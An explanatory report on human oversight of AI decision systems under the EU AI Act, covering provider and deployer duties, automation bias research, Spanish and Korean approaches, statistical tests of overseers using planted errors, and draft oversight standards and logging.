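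The text fairly strongly suggests that deployers must implement the oversight measures the provider specifies. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must include the human oversight measures. Under Article 26(1), the deployer must take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to those instructions. If the instructions require a trained recruiter to read every rejected application, a supermarket that doesn't arrange this isn't following them. Article 26(1) also refers to paragraph 3, where the phrase "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider" would make little sense if implementation were optional.

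Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the assessment must cover the oversight measures implemented under the instructions for use. But this duty mainly applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and credit and insurance companies. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many employment systems fall outside it, so the supermarket would probably not have to write an assessment.

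A weaker version of their argument still holds. The employer's duty is only as demanding as the provider's instructions, and the provider wants to sell software. If one vendor tells customers to spend five minutes on each rejection, which would take the chain 108 hours, a competitor that recommends only "appropriate human review" will look cheaper because it requires almost no work. An authority could object that such a vague instruction isn't commensurate with the risk, but only after finding it. Until then, the supermarket could follow the instruction fully and still confirm its rejections in batches.

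The gap is therefore more in what the instructions contain than in the duty to follow them. Both companies can be fined for breaching their duties. For large companies, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine gives a provider some reason to write specific instructions, but vague ones are harder to prove inadequate.

### A duty to keep other people aware of their own bias

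The most unusual item in paragraph 4 concerns automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Commission included it in its first draft in April 2021, and the legislative history contains little explanation of why. The Act names no other cognitive bias, not even the opposite tendency to distrust an algorithm more than a person.

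The duty is odd because the provider owes it, but the automation bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Laux and Ruschemeier list causes proposed by psychologists, including tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability for results and interface design. A software company controls the interface and the instructions. The supermarket using the software controls most of the rest, yet Article 14 mentions only the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that it is plausible, but not certain, that deployers have a matching duty under Article 26, since a recruiter who knows nothing about automation bias lacks the necessary competence and training.

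Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a matter of giving notice. For example, a provider might consider its work done once a line at the top of the screen reminds recruiters that people tend to trust software too much. They argue that the article demands effective oversight, so a provider has to find out whether its measures work. If the measures don't work, any bias that occurs could count as evidence that the provider failed.

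A notice alone probably isn't enough, because Article 14(1) requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. But whether automation bias shows a breach by the provider should depend on who caused the bias. If an employer gives a recruiter five seconds for each rejection, her agreement with the software is little evidence of a flaw in the provider's design. It would be more reasonable to ask whether the provider tested its interface on people working under realistic conditions, and what it changed as a result.

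Proving that bias occurred would be difficult. One wrong decision is rarely enough proof, because careful recruiters make mistakes too. Psychologists usually detect bias in experiments with many decisions, which would be slow and expensive to run for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and the time stamps in the logs.

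The experts would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that promises selection rates within the American four-fifths ratio. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software recommends four men and three women, a ratio of 0.75. A recruiter sees the figure and accepts the list. She may have trusted the software too much, or she may have reasonably concluded that a difference of one person means little. The provider's threshold can't determine which explanation is correct, because she has to consider EU equality law, which has no fixed threshold.

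A provider worried about liability might instead push recruiters to override the system too often. If a recruiter reversed 300 of the 1,300 rejections at random, she would send about 32 of the 140 qualified applicants to interviews, along with 268 unqualified people. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted this kind of error because it at least leaves the power to decide with a person. Much of the burden would fall on the employer, but in some uses, such as medicine, a needless override could harm the person it was supposed to protect.

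### Spain's reading

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), answers several of these questions in its guide to Article 14, but the guide is only advisory. The agency wrote it with companies and experts in a Spanish pilot project and plans to update it as European standards and guidelines develop.

On the disputed gap, the guide says that the provider supplies oversight measures and the deployer "must implement them." The deployer also decides how much the system may do by itself, and the provider builds the mechanisms for each level of autonomy. The system should record the action it proposed and the action a person took, which would let an authority calculate how often the supermarket's recruiters disagree with the software.

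To address automation bias, AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the software deliberately produces some wrong outputs so the employer can see whether its staff notice. The hiring tool, for example, might place an obviously qualified applicant near the bottom of the list. The provider should make this mode available only in test environments, so that no real applicant loses an interview because of a planted mistake. This goes well beyond an on-screen notice, but recruiters may be more alert in a training session than on an ordinary afternoon, so a good result there doesn't prove much about daily work.

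AESIA is stricter about approval than Article 14. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even if the number of actions is large, and advises against relying on a person who can only reverse actions afterwards, because some harm to fundamental rights is difficult to undo. In one of its examples, a system proposes amounts of public aid for families and an official examines the applications one by one. That seems workable if the official has time.

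The guide's other example is an insulin pump, with a doctor who validates each dose before the patient receives it. This might work for doses that change every few weeks, but many modern pumps adjust insulin every five minutes, or 288 times a day. No doctor could approve each adjustment, and a patient would be worse off if the pump waited. Article 14 requires measures to fit the system's autonomy and context, so a provider can take account of this. A general preference for approval in advance suits such a device badly. It could also lead the supermarket back to 1,300 quick clicks if it adopts the approval step without the staff to carry it out.

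### South Korea's shorter duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is less detailed on oversight than Article 14 of the EU Act. Its Article 34 requires businesses to provide human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in hiring and loan screening. They must also take measures on risk management, explanations, user protection and record-keeping. The Act has no list of abilities like the one in Article 14, and doesn't mention automation bias, a stop button or checks by a second person. The science and technology minister can publish more detailed measures and recommend that businesses follow them.

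The Korean wording is more direct than Article 14 because it requires supervision itself, while Article 14 requires a system that people can supervise. But the Korean duty applies to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it, and the Korean Act gives users no oversight duty. An employer that buys a hiring tool and uses it only on its own applicants may count as a user. The vendor would then be responsible for supervising software that runs in another company's personnel department, where it can't choose the recruiters or set their workload. Article 26 of the EU Act assigns that supervision to the employer.

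The penalties are also much lower. If a Korean business neglects supervision, the ministry can order it to correct the problem and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. A rejected applicant in Seoul may get more from South Korea's data-protection law, which since March 2024 has let people demand an explanation or a review of fully automated decisions.

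## Can people do what oversight laws ask of them?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for overseers to detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and override a system when it is wrong. Psychologists studied people in such roles long before the Act, first in cockpits and control rooms and later with software that advises on loans, grades and diagnoses. In their experiments, people usually correct some of the machine's errors, but they miss many and add mistakes of their own.

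### Noticing, judging and acting

Suppose a benefits office uses software to approve or refuse claims, and an official reviews the results. To correct a wrong refusal, she has to notice evidence against it in the file, conclude that the software made a mistake, and change the decision. A tired official may overlook a payslip that contradicts the refusal. An inexperienced one may see it and think it irrelevant. One whose manager complains about overrides may recognize the mistake but let the refusal stand.

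In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, discusses a dozen flawed assumptions that regulators and organisations tend to make about such people. Most of the assumptions concern one of these steps.

Software may not detect that a case is unusual, and it needs a specific mechanism to hand one to a human, yet people often assume the handover will happen. The EDPS also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", since companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator and then ask the operator to check the machine.

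An external audit of VioGén, Spanish software that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This may mean that the recommendations influenced the officers' own judgment, contrary to the common assumption that an overseer's opinion is unaffected by a recommendation, but a high rate of agreement alone doesn't prove that they deferred to the software.

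Organisations assume that a person with an override button is free to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to change it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

### Sensitivity and readiness to intervene

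Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for problems such as telling aircraft from noise on a radar screen. In oversight, the "signal" is a wrong decision by the software. Each review then has one of four outcomes:

- Hit: the official overturns a wrong decision.
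- Miss: she leaves a wrong decision in place.
- False alarm: she overturns a correct decision.
- Correct rejection: she leaves a correct decision in place.

The theory separates two things that an override rate combines. Sensitivity is how well the official can tell wrong decisions from correct ones, and response bias is how ready she is to intervene, regardless of that ability. If she becomes more suspicious of the software without learning anything new about its mistakes, she will catch more errors but also overturn more correct decisions.

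The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. An official who catches 70% of errors and overturns 5% of correct decisions has a d′ of 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2. An official who overturned decisions at random would have a d′ of zero, however many she overturned.

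An overseer also needs relevant cues to monitor a system successfully, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). A payslip in a single file may show that a refusal was inaccurate, but one file will rarely show that the software treats women worse than men. That usually becomes visible only across many files, so an official who reviews claims one at a time may be good at spotting inaccurate decisions and still miss almost all discrimination.

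### What one overseer does to 10,000 decisions

An official with a d′ of 2.2 who catches 70% of the software's errors can still add more errors than she removes if errors are rare. Suppose the software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and 1% of them are wrong. The official catches 70 of the 100 errors and misses 30. She also overturns 5% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which introduces 495 new errors. The total rises from 100 to 525, and only 70 of her 565 overrides, about 12%, are right.

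Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate produces many mistakes. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

| Situation | Errors without her | Missed | Introduced | Errors with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 30 | 495 | 525 |
| She overturns only 0.5% of correct decisions | 100 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| A colleague must confirm each override | 100 | 51 | 25 | 76 |
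| The software is wrong in 10% of cases | 1,000 | 300 | 450 | 750 |

In the second row, her false alarms are rare enough that she does more good than harm. If she catches 70% of errors, she breaks even when she overturns about 0.7% of correct decisions, or one in 140. She can't reach that rate just by being more cautious, because she would also catch fewer errors. On the standard model, if she were no better at telling errors from correct decisions but overturned only one correct decision in a thousand, she would catch about 18 of the 100 errors and introduce about 10. That would leave 92 errors in total, which is close to the lowest she can reach without better information or more skill.

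A second review removes most of the wrong overrides. In the third row, a colleague with the same abilities independently reviews the 565 overrides before they take effect. He confirms 49 of the 70 right ones and about 25 of the 495 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the surviving overrides are right. This requires only 565 extra reviews. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a correct decision that looks wrong to one official may also look wrong to the other.

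In the last row, the official helps because the software is much worse. Given her abilities, oversight reduces the number of errors only if the software is wrong in more than about one case in 15. This is a problem for lawmakers because a system with that many errors may not be fit for use. The EDPS warns against using human oversight to justify deploying defective software.

Some errors often matter more than others, which a simple count ignores. In the original example, the official introduces about seven errors for each one she removes, so her work is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than seven times as much harm as a needless override. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* describes a plausible case in which a system checks pills. A false alarm causes a minor disruption, but a miss could lead to a patient getting the wrong medicine.

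The example's numbers are invented, but older experiments fit the pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. These experiments tested AI that is now outdated. AI has since become better than people at many more tasks, so the AI is probably the better of the two more often now.

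### Professionals with fair and discriminatory advice

Experiments on volunteers may underestimate how well people who review decisions for a living do so. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, therefore recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from Germany and Italy. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they would stop software from discriminating.

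The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay money lent to them. They trained software to predict who would do well. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Those in hiring earned money for each sum that a chosen applicant had solved, and those in banking earned what a chosen applicant had repaid. A third of the professionals worked without a tool. Another third had a "generic" tool that used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had a "fair" tool that ignored both.

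The professionals did not defer much to either tool. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the study's conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the professionals chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time even when the software rated that applicant two grades higher. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

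Yet the generic tool, which was discriminatory, still changed the outcome. Professionals working alone had somewhat favoured women. With the fair tool they showed no such preference, and with the generic tool they discriminated against both women and Italians. They followed the generic tool about as often as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate and the screen showed a minus sign beside "Female".

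These overseers often overrode the software, but not specifically when it was unfair. In signal detection terms, they had little sensitivity to discrimination, or little wish to act on it. Their own preferences, such as German participants' preference for German applicants, affected their choices as much with either tool as without one. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw their job as representing their employer's perspective and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

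The experiment's task, adding sums for a few euros, was very different from a career, and its software was a simple statistical model. But the participants knew what the tool did, which real recruiters often won't know.

Online volunteers followed AI advice far more readily in a University of Washington experiment. Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 volunteers to choose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. With neutral advice or none, they selected candidates of different races at equal rates. With biased advice, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. The design may explain part of the difference between the two studies. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so a volunteer could follow the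 biased advice without choosing anyone who looked worse.

### When experts accept a machine's mistake

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Errors of commission occur when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission occur when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Recent experiments with professionals have mostly tested the first kind.

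Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers marked each of the exercise's five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the right grade by counting. The right grade was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the other half that an algorithm had.

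When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an algorithm ended up 1.59 points from the right grade on average, compared with 1.39 for those who thought it came from a colleague. Using a regression, the researchers estimated the AI label's effect at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. Deference was strongest among younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers, who are perhaps the people a school would choose to oversee such a tool.

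The asymmetry matters because most people who complain about automated decisions think they were treated too harshly. If recruiters or loan officers behave like these teachers, they will be least likely to correct the machine when an applicant most needs it. However, the teachers' only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, and their average error was also large under the human label. Much of the problem was that they stayed close to the first number they saw.

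Participants in a German experiment had a harder task, because their software became less accurate as they worked. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 participants classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was right 90% of the time in the first ten cases, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

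The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. They did worse than the software in the first block and better in the other three, much as one would expect from the older meta-analysis. By the end, the AI had been wrong ten times in a row, but only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting after the experiment that it had become less reliable. Eighteen did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

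Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and the accuracy of these first answers stayed about the same throughout. But in the last three blocks, final answers were on average less accurate than the unaided ones. The doctors had enough sensitivity to do better but lost some of it in their final answers. As the AI failed, their confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in it, which suggests that they doubted themselves first.

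These experiments used a label or simulated advice instead of a live AI model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan with advice from ChatGPT-4o, which is now an old model. Doctors who received sound advice on six cases averaged 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases averaged 73%. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this doesn't necessarily help the overseer. Rarer errors are harder to stay alert for, and when the model is right more often, a larger share of her overrides are wrong.

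### Does overseeing a machine erode skill?

An overseer who rarely does the underlying task may lose the ability to judge whether it is done well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who rely on AI practise less, pay less attention and are least prepared in the rare moments when they have to step in. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and there is still little direct evidence for this claim.

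*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after Polish clinics introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. These were experienced doctors treating real patients, but the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the drop.

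Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial of learning rather than skill loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, and those without it scored 67%. An employer that gives AI to its trainees today may therefore have fewer people able to oversee it in ten years.

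Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the task without AI. A benefits office could have each official decide a few claims a week from scratch. This takes time, but it is probably the most direct way to keep a skill. Pilots practise in simulators for much the same reason.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Lawmakers most often turn to training as the remedy, but general training seems to do little. All the doctors in the ChatGPT experiment had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Professional experience protects only partly. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 45% of the time when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists were right only 20%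 to 25% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

More specific training seems to work better. The EDPS cites research in which people who saw the system fail during training later showed less automation bias. In the Washington hiring experiment, bias fell by 13% when volunteers first took a test of their unconscious associations. But *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) finds that the reported benefits of training and of displaying confidence scores are inconsistent. An employer therefore can't assume that a course that worked elsewhere will work for its own staff.

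Explaining a system's recommendations can improve people's decisions or make them worse. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when software recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple explanation. The hiring and banking professionals also saw explanations, with a plus or minus beside each characteristic, but these did not stop the discrimination.

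*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. If the benefits software gives a missing payslip as the reason for refusing a claim, the official can look for the payslip in the file in a few seconds. If it cites an overall pattern of risk, she has to assess the whole claim again to check the explanation, and she may well accept it because it sounds competent.

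Another popular idea is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer, one of several techniques that psychologists call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other forcing techniques with 199 online volunteers, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from simulated AI. The techniques reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, though people liked the most effective designs least.

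Schlicker and colleagues expected the same from their doctors but did not find it. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, doctors who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The sample was too small to conclude that judging first is harmful, but a first opinion protects a patient only if the doctor sticks to it. Judging first may still be worthwhile because it keeps people in practice and leaves a record of what they thought before they saw the AI's answer.

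Planted errors address the problem that real errors are rare and therefore easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a target object in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A benefits official whose software is wrong 1% of the time is in a similar position.

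Airport security has long used a system called Threat Image Projection. At unpredictable intervals, it inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and then shows whether the screener caught it. The EDPS recommends it as a model for keeping overseers attentive. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers could plant errors in an AI's output and give people who miss them a break, another task or more training. These checks would take place during ordinary work, unlike the test mode that Spain's regulator proposes, so an employer would have to make sure that a planted refusal never reached a real claimant.

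Planted errors may also increase false alarms, a drawback their supporters rarely mention. Later experiments by Wolfe and his colleagues suggest that when targets become more common, people mainly become more willing to report them, without getting much better at telling them from harmless objects. As a result, they catch more targets but also raise more false alarms. A false alarm at an airport means opening a suitcase, but in the benefits office each additional percentage point of false alarms turns 99 correct decisions into wrong ones, and there are only 100 real errors to find.

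## How could anyone test whether oversight is effective?

An employer that plants errors in its software's output can count how many its staff catch. A regulator could use the same count to judge whether people can "effectively" oversee the system, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires. But no law yet sets the share of errors an overseer has to catch, and checking whether a company has a training course and a stop button is much easier than running this test.

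### Checklists and experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe checklists and experiments as opposite ends of a range. With a checklist, an auditor turns Article 14 into statements and ticks the ones that are true. The statements might be that the overseer knows people tend to trust AI too much, that she has had adequate training in the system's capacities and limitations, and that there is a stop button. With an experiment, researchers observe overseers for a set period and measure whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and correct bad decisions.

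The supermarket chain could pass all three checklist items with very little effort. A recruiter could take the course, read the warning, and then spend five seconds confirming each of 1,300 rejections. The checklist would show only that she had the means to correct the software. Auditors could add items about her skills or the maximum length of her shifts, but Langer and colleagues point out that such a list has no natural end.

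An experiment measures what the checklist leaves out, but it needs people who can design studies and interpret the results, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. Results from one job may not apply to another, because someone watching a driverless car has to stay alert for hours, while a recruiter may need training in ethical reasoning. Companies may also have to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff, and nobody has settled how often.

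If regulators adopt neither approach, small companies won't know whether they comply, and almost any arrangement could count as compliant. A company can always explain afterwards why its oversight of the software was the best possible.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That rule would miss the supermarket, because its checklist results are clear. Running an experiment would make more sense when many people could be harmed, or when the records look suspicious, for example because reviews take five seconds on average.

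### What 45 out of 50 shows

Suppose the chain plants 50 wrong rejections among the software's real ones, and a recruiter catches 45. Her detection rate in the test is 90%, but she might have done better or worse with a different 50. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. One common formula, Wilson's, is:

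(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed detection rate, 0.9, n is the number of planted errors, 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval for her true detection rate runs from about 79% to 96%. If she caught 180 of 200, four times as many planted errors, it would run from about 85% to 93%, roughly half as wide.

This uncertainty complicates any pass mark. The table shows how often overseers of different ability would catch at least 45 of 50.

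| True detection rate | Chance of catching at least 45 of 50 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 85% | 22% |
| 80% | 5% |

If a regulator wanted overseers to catch 90% of errors and set the pass mark at 45 out of 50, an overseer whose true detection rate is 90% would fail 38% of the time. The regulator therefore has to choose both a detection rate and how often it is willing to fail overseers who meet it.

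Planting errors saves work because the testers already know which decisions are wrong. If the chain waited for natural errors and 1% of the software's decisions were wrong, it would need about 5,000 reviewed decisions to get 50 errors. Someone else would then have to reassess all 5,000, because a mistake the recruiter missed looks the same in the records as a correct decision. At 20 minutes each, that would take nearly 1,700 hours.

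Planting errors reduces the number of files she has to read only if the testers make errors more common than usual. At one planted error per 100 files, a test with 50 errors still takes 5,000 files. The chain could put all 50 into 500 files, but people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common, so the test would probably overstate how well she does on an ordinary day. The chain would do better to spread the planted errors over several months of normal work, when she has to read the files anyway.

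The test also has to count false alarms, because a recruiter who reversed every rejection would catch 50 out of 50. A certificate that gave only her detection rate could look excellent even if she introduced more errors than she removed, as the official in the benefits office did.

An average can hide differences between people. If five recruiters each face ten planted errors, four might catch all ten and the fifth only five. The total is again 45 out of 50, but applicants whose files go to the fifth recruiter are much less protected. The interval above doesn't account for such differences, so a regulator should also ask for each person's results.

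A provider may want to compare two designs before selling the software. If a new screen raises the detection rate from 80% to 90%, the provider would need about 200 planted errors with each screen to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. That is feasible for a large software company but expensive for a small one.

Testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and they need to know the right answer. They can easily put an obviously qualified applicant among the rejections, but planting an unfair pattern across hundreds of files is harder because people disagree about which patterns are unfair. Langer and colleagues ask whether a fairness-monitoring tool has succeeded if it detects only one type of violation. The same question applies to a recruiter who notices bias against women but not against older applicants.

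### The draft European standard on oversight

CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, are drafting a technical standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which is meant to become the harmonised standard for Article 14. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to BSI's British comment page, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly intended for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It is not specific to any sector.

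DIN publishes the table of contents free of charge and sells the text from €105.20. The headings reveal the draft's topics but not its requirements. They divide oversight measures into three categories, which might look like this in the supermarket:

- Retrospective review: a recruiter checks a sample of last week's rejections.
- Alert-triggered intervention: the software holds its letters and calls a recruiter when something unusual happens.
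- Continuous monitoring: a recruiter watches the results as they come in.

None of these headings refers specifically to a person who approves every decision in advance, which the 2019 guidelines call a human in the loop. But a separate clause on remote biometric identification covers preventing the use of unreviewed identifications.

Each category needs a different test. With alerts, for instance, testing only the recruiter would be misleading. If the software raises an alert for 60% of its errors and she corrects 90% of those, together they correct only 54%.

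The draft also has clauses on reaction time and overload. A recruiter who finds a mistake after 15 minutes can't stop a letter that is sent after ten, so a realistic test would count only the errors she catches in time. It would also give her a normal workload. Another clause covers systems for which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Its effect depends largely on who decides this and what a provider has to do instead, because a provider might call intervention infeasible when it is merely expensive.

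Awareness of automation bias and testing for it have separate headings. Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, but *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, lists "prevention" of the bias among the article's requirements. A recruiter can show awareness in a short quiz, but testing whether she resists the bias requires something like planted errors. The testing clause shares one page with the awareness clause and the start of the next topic, so it probably doesn't contain a detailed experimental method.

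The European Commission has to approve the standard before it can have legal effect. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman that, under its checklist, AI standards should have reproducible tests and requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices. A planted-error test can be reproducible because another laboratory can repeat the method, even if chance changes the score.

Under another criterion on the checklist, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This is more awkward for human oversight, because its effectiveness depends heavily on resources. A provider could show that trained recruiters with five minutes per file catch 90% of errors on its screen, and the supermarket could then give its own recruiters five seconds per file. The draft has a clause on measures that the deployer carries out, and it could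 require the provider to state the conditions under which its test results hold. Whether the supermarket meets those conditions would still be a matter for Article 26 and the authorities.

An international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers how people control and monitor AI systems throughout their life cycle. It extends an earlier technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200.

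| | prEN 18229-3 | ISO/IEC 42105 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Requirements and guidance | Guidance |
| Intended users | Mainly providers | All types of organisation |
| Presumption of conformity with the AI Act | Yes, once the EU's Official Journal references it | No |
| Listed status | Draft; comments closed on 7 October 2026 | Draft; vote closed in February 2026 |
| Price of the draft | From €105.20 | From €74.40 |

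The supermarket might find the international document more useful, because it also covers organisations that only use AI, but it doesn't give a provider the same legal protection. The Commission has already rejected another international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's requirements for quality management, partly because that standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act.

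The European standard on oversight may be published only shortly before companies need it. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft standard on quality management failed its first vote in January 2026 and received 1,288 comments. The finished version came out in October. If the oversight standard also takes about nine months from the end of its comment period, it will appear in July 2027, and the Commission will then have to assess it before the duties for hiring software begin in December.

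### What logs can prove

Regulators could also check logs, which takes little extra work because Article 12 already requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. An earlier part of the same draft standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers logging and defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning, so that an authority or provider can check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

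This definition covers the software but not the overseer. The logging draft's only heading about the people who review outputs is in the part on remote biometric identification. A hiring tool's log might therefore show how the software scored an applicant but not what the recruiter did with the score.

Another weakness of logs is that companies delete them, and the draft could help with this. Employers must keep logs for at least six months, but a rejected applicant may not learn of a pattern of discrimination until much later. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft would require a retention period long enough for somebody to identify the harm and its cause.

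Even a complete log may not show a court whether a person could have intervened. Suppose the supermarket's log shows that user 17 confirmed a rejection at 10:14:05 and that the letter left one second later. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can establish whether someone could have intervened only if it contains the facts on which the answer depends. This log doesn't show whether user 17 had the authority to reverse the rejection at that moment or enough time to do so. Many companies protect their logs against tampering, but this proves only that nobody changed the entries afterwards.

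Janssen adds that a record must connect events to legal categories. From a log entry that reads only "status changed", nobody can tell whether the recruiter overruled the software or corrected a spelling mistake. A better log would label overrides. It would also include the recruiter's permissions at the time, when she opened the file and when the letter was due to be sent.

Janssen presents these features as necessary but not sufficient, since a company can keep a perfectly structured record that is false. The argument is still untested. Janssen plans to give three panels of experts different kinds of records and compare how many questions they answer correctly.

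The argument covers facts about particular events and excludes statistical properties such as fairness. Effectiveness seems to be statistical too, because one rejection can't show how often a recruiter catches mistakes. Even a thousand log entries in which she agreed with the software can't show whether she should have disagreed.

Planting incorrect rejections among the cases that people review would help test whether they catch errors. If the log marks the planted cases, an inspector can calculate the detection rate, the false alarm rate and how long each correction took. The inspector should choose the planted cases, or at least check them, because a company that designs its own test can make the errors easy to spot.

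### Should standards bodies decide?

Some of these choices concern how much harm the public should accept. The supermarket's software wrongly rejects 140 qualified applicants. If recruiters catch 80% of those mistakes, 28 people still lose an interview, and if they catch 90%, 14 do. Legislators left such choices open, so if the standard sets a pass mark, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, will have chosen it.

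The Commission defends this arrangement mainly by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes detailed knowledge of the industry. It also argues that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. Committees can also revise a standard without waiting for Parliament to amend a statute, which is useful when the evidence about overseers changes every year.

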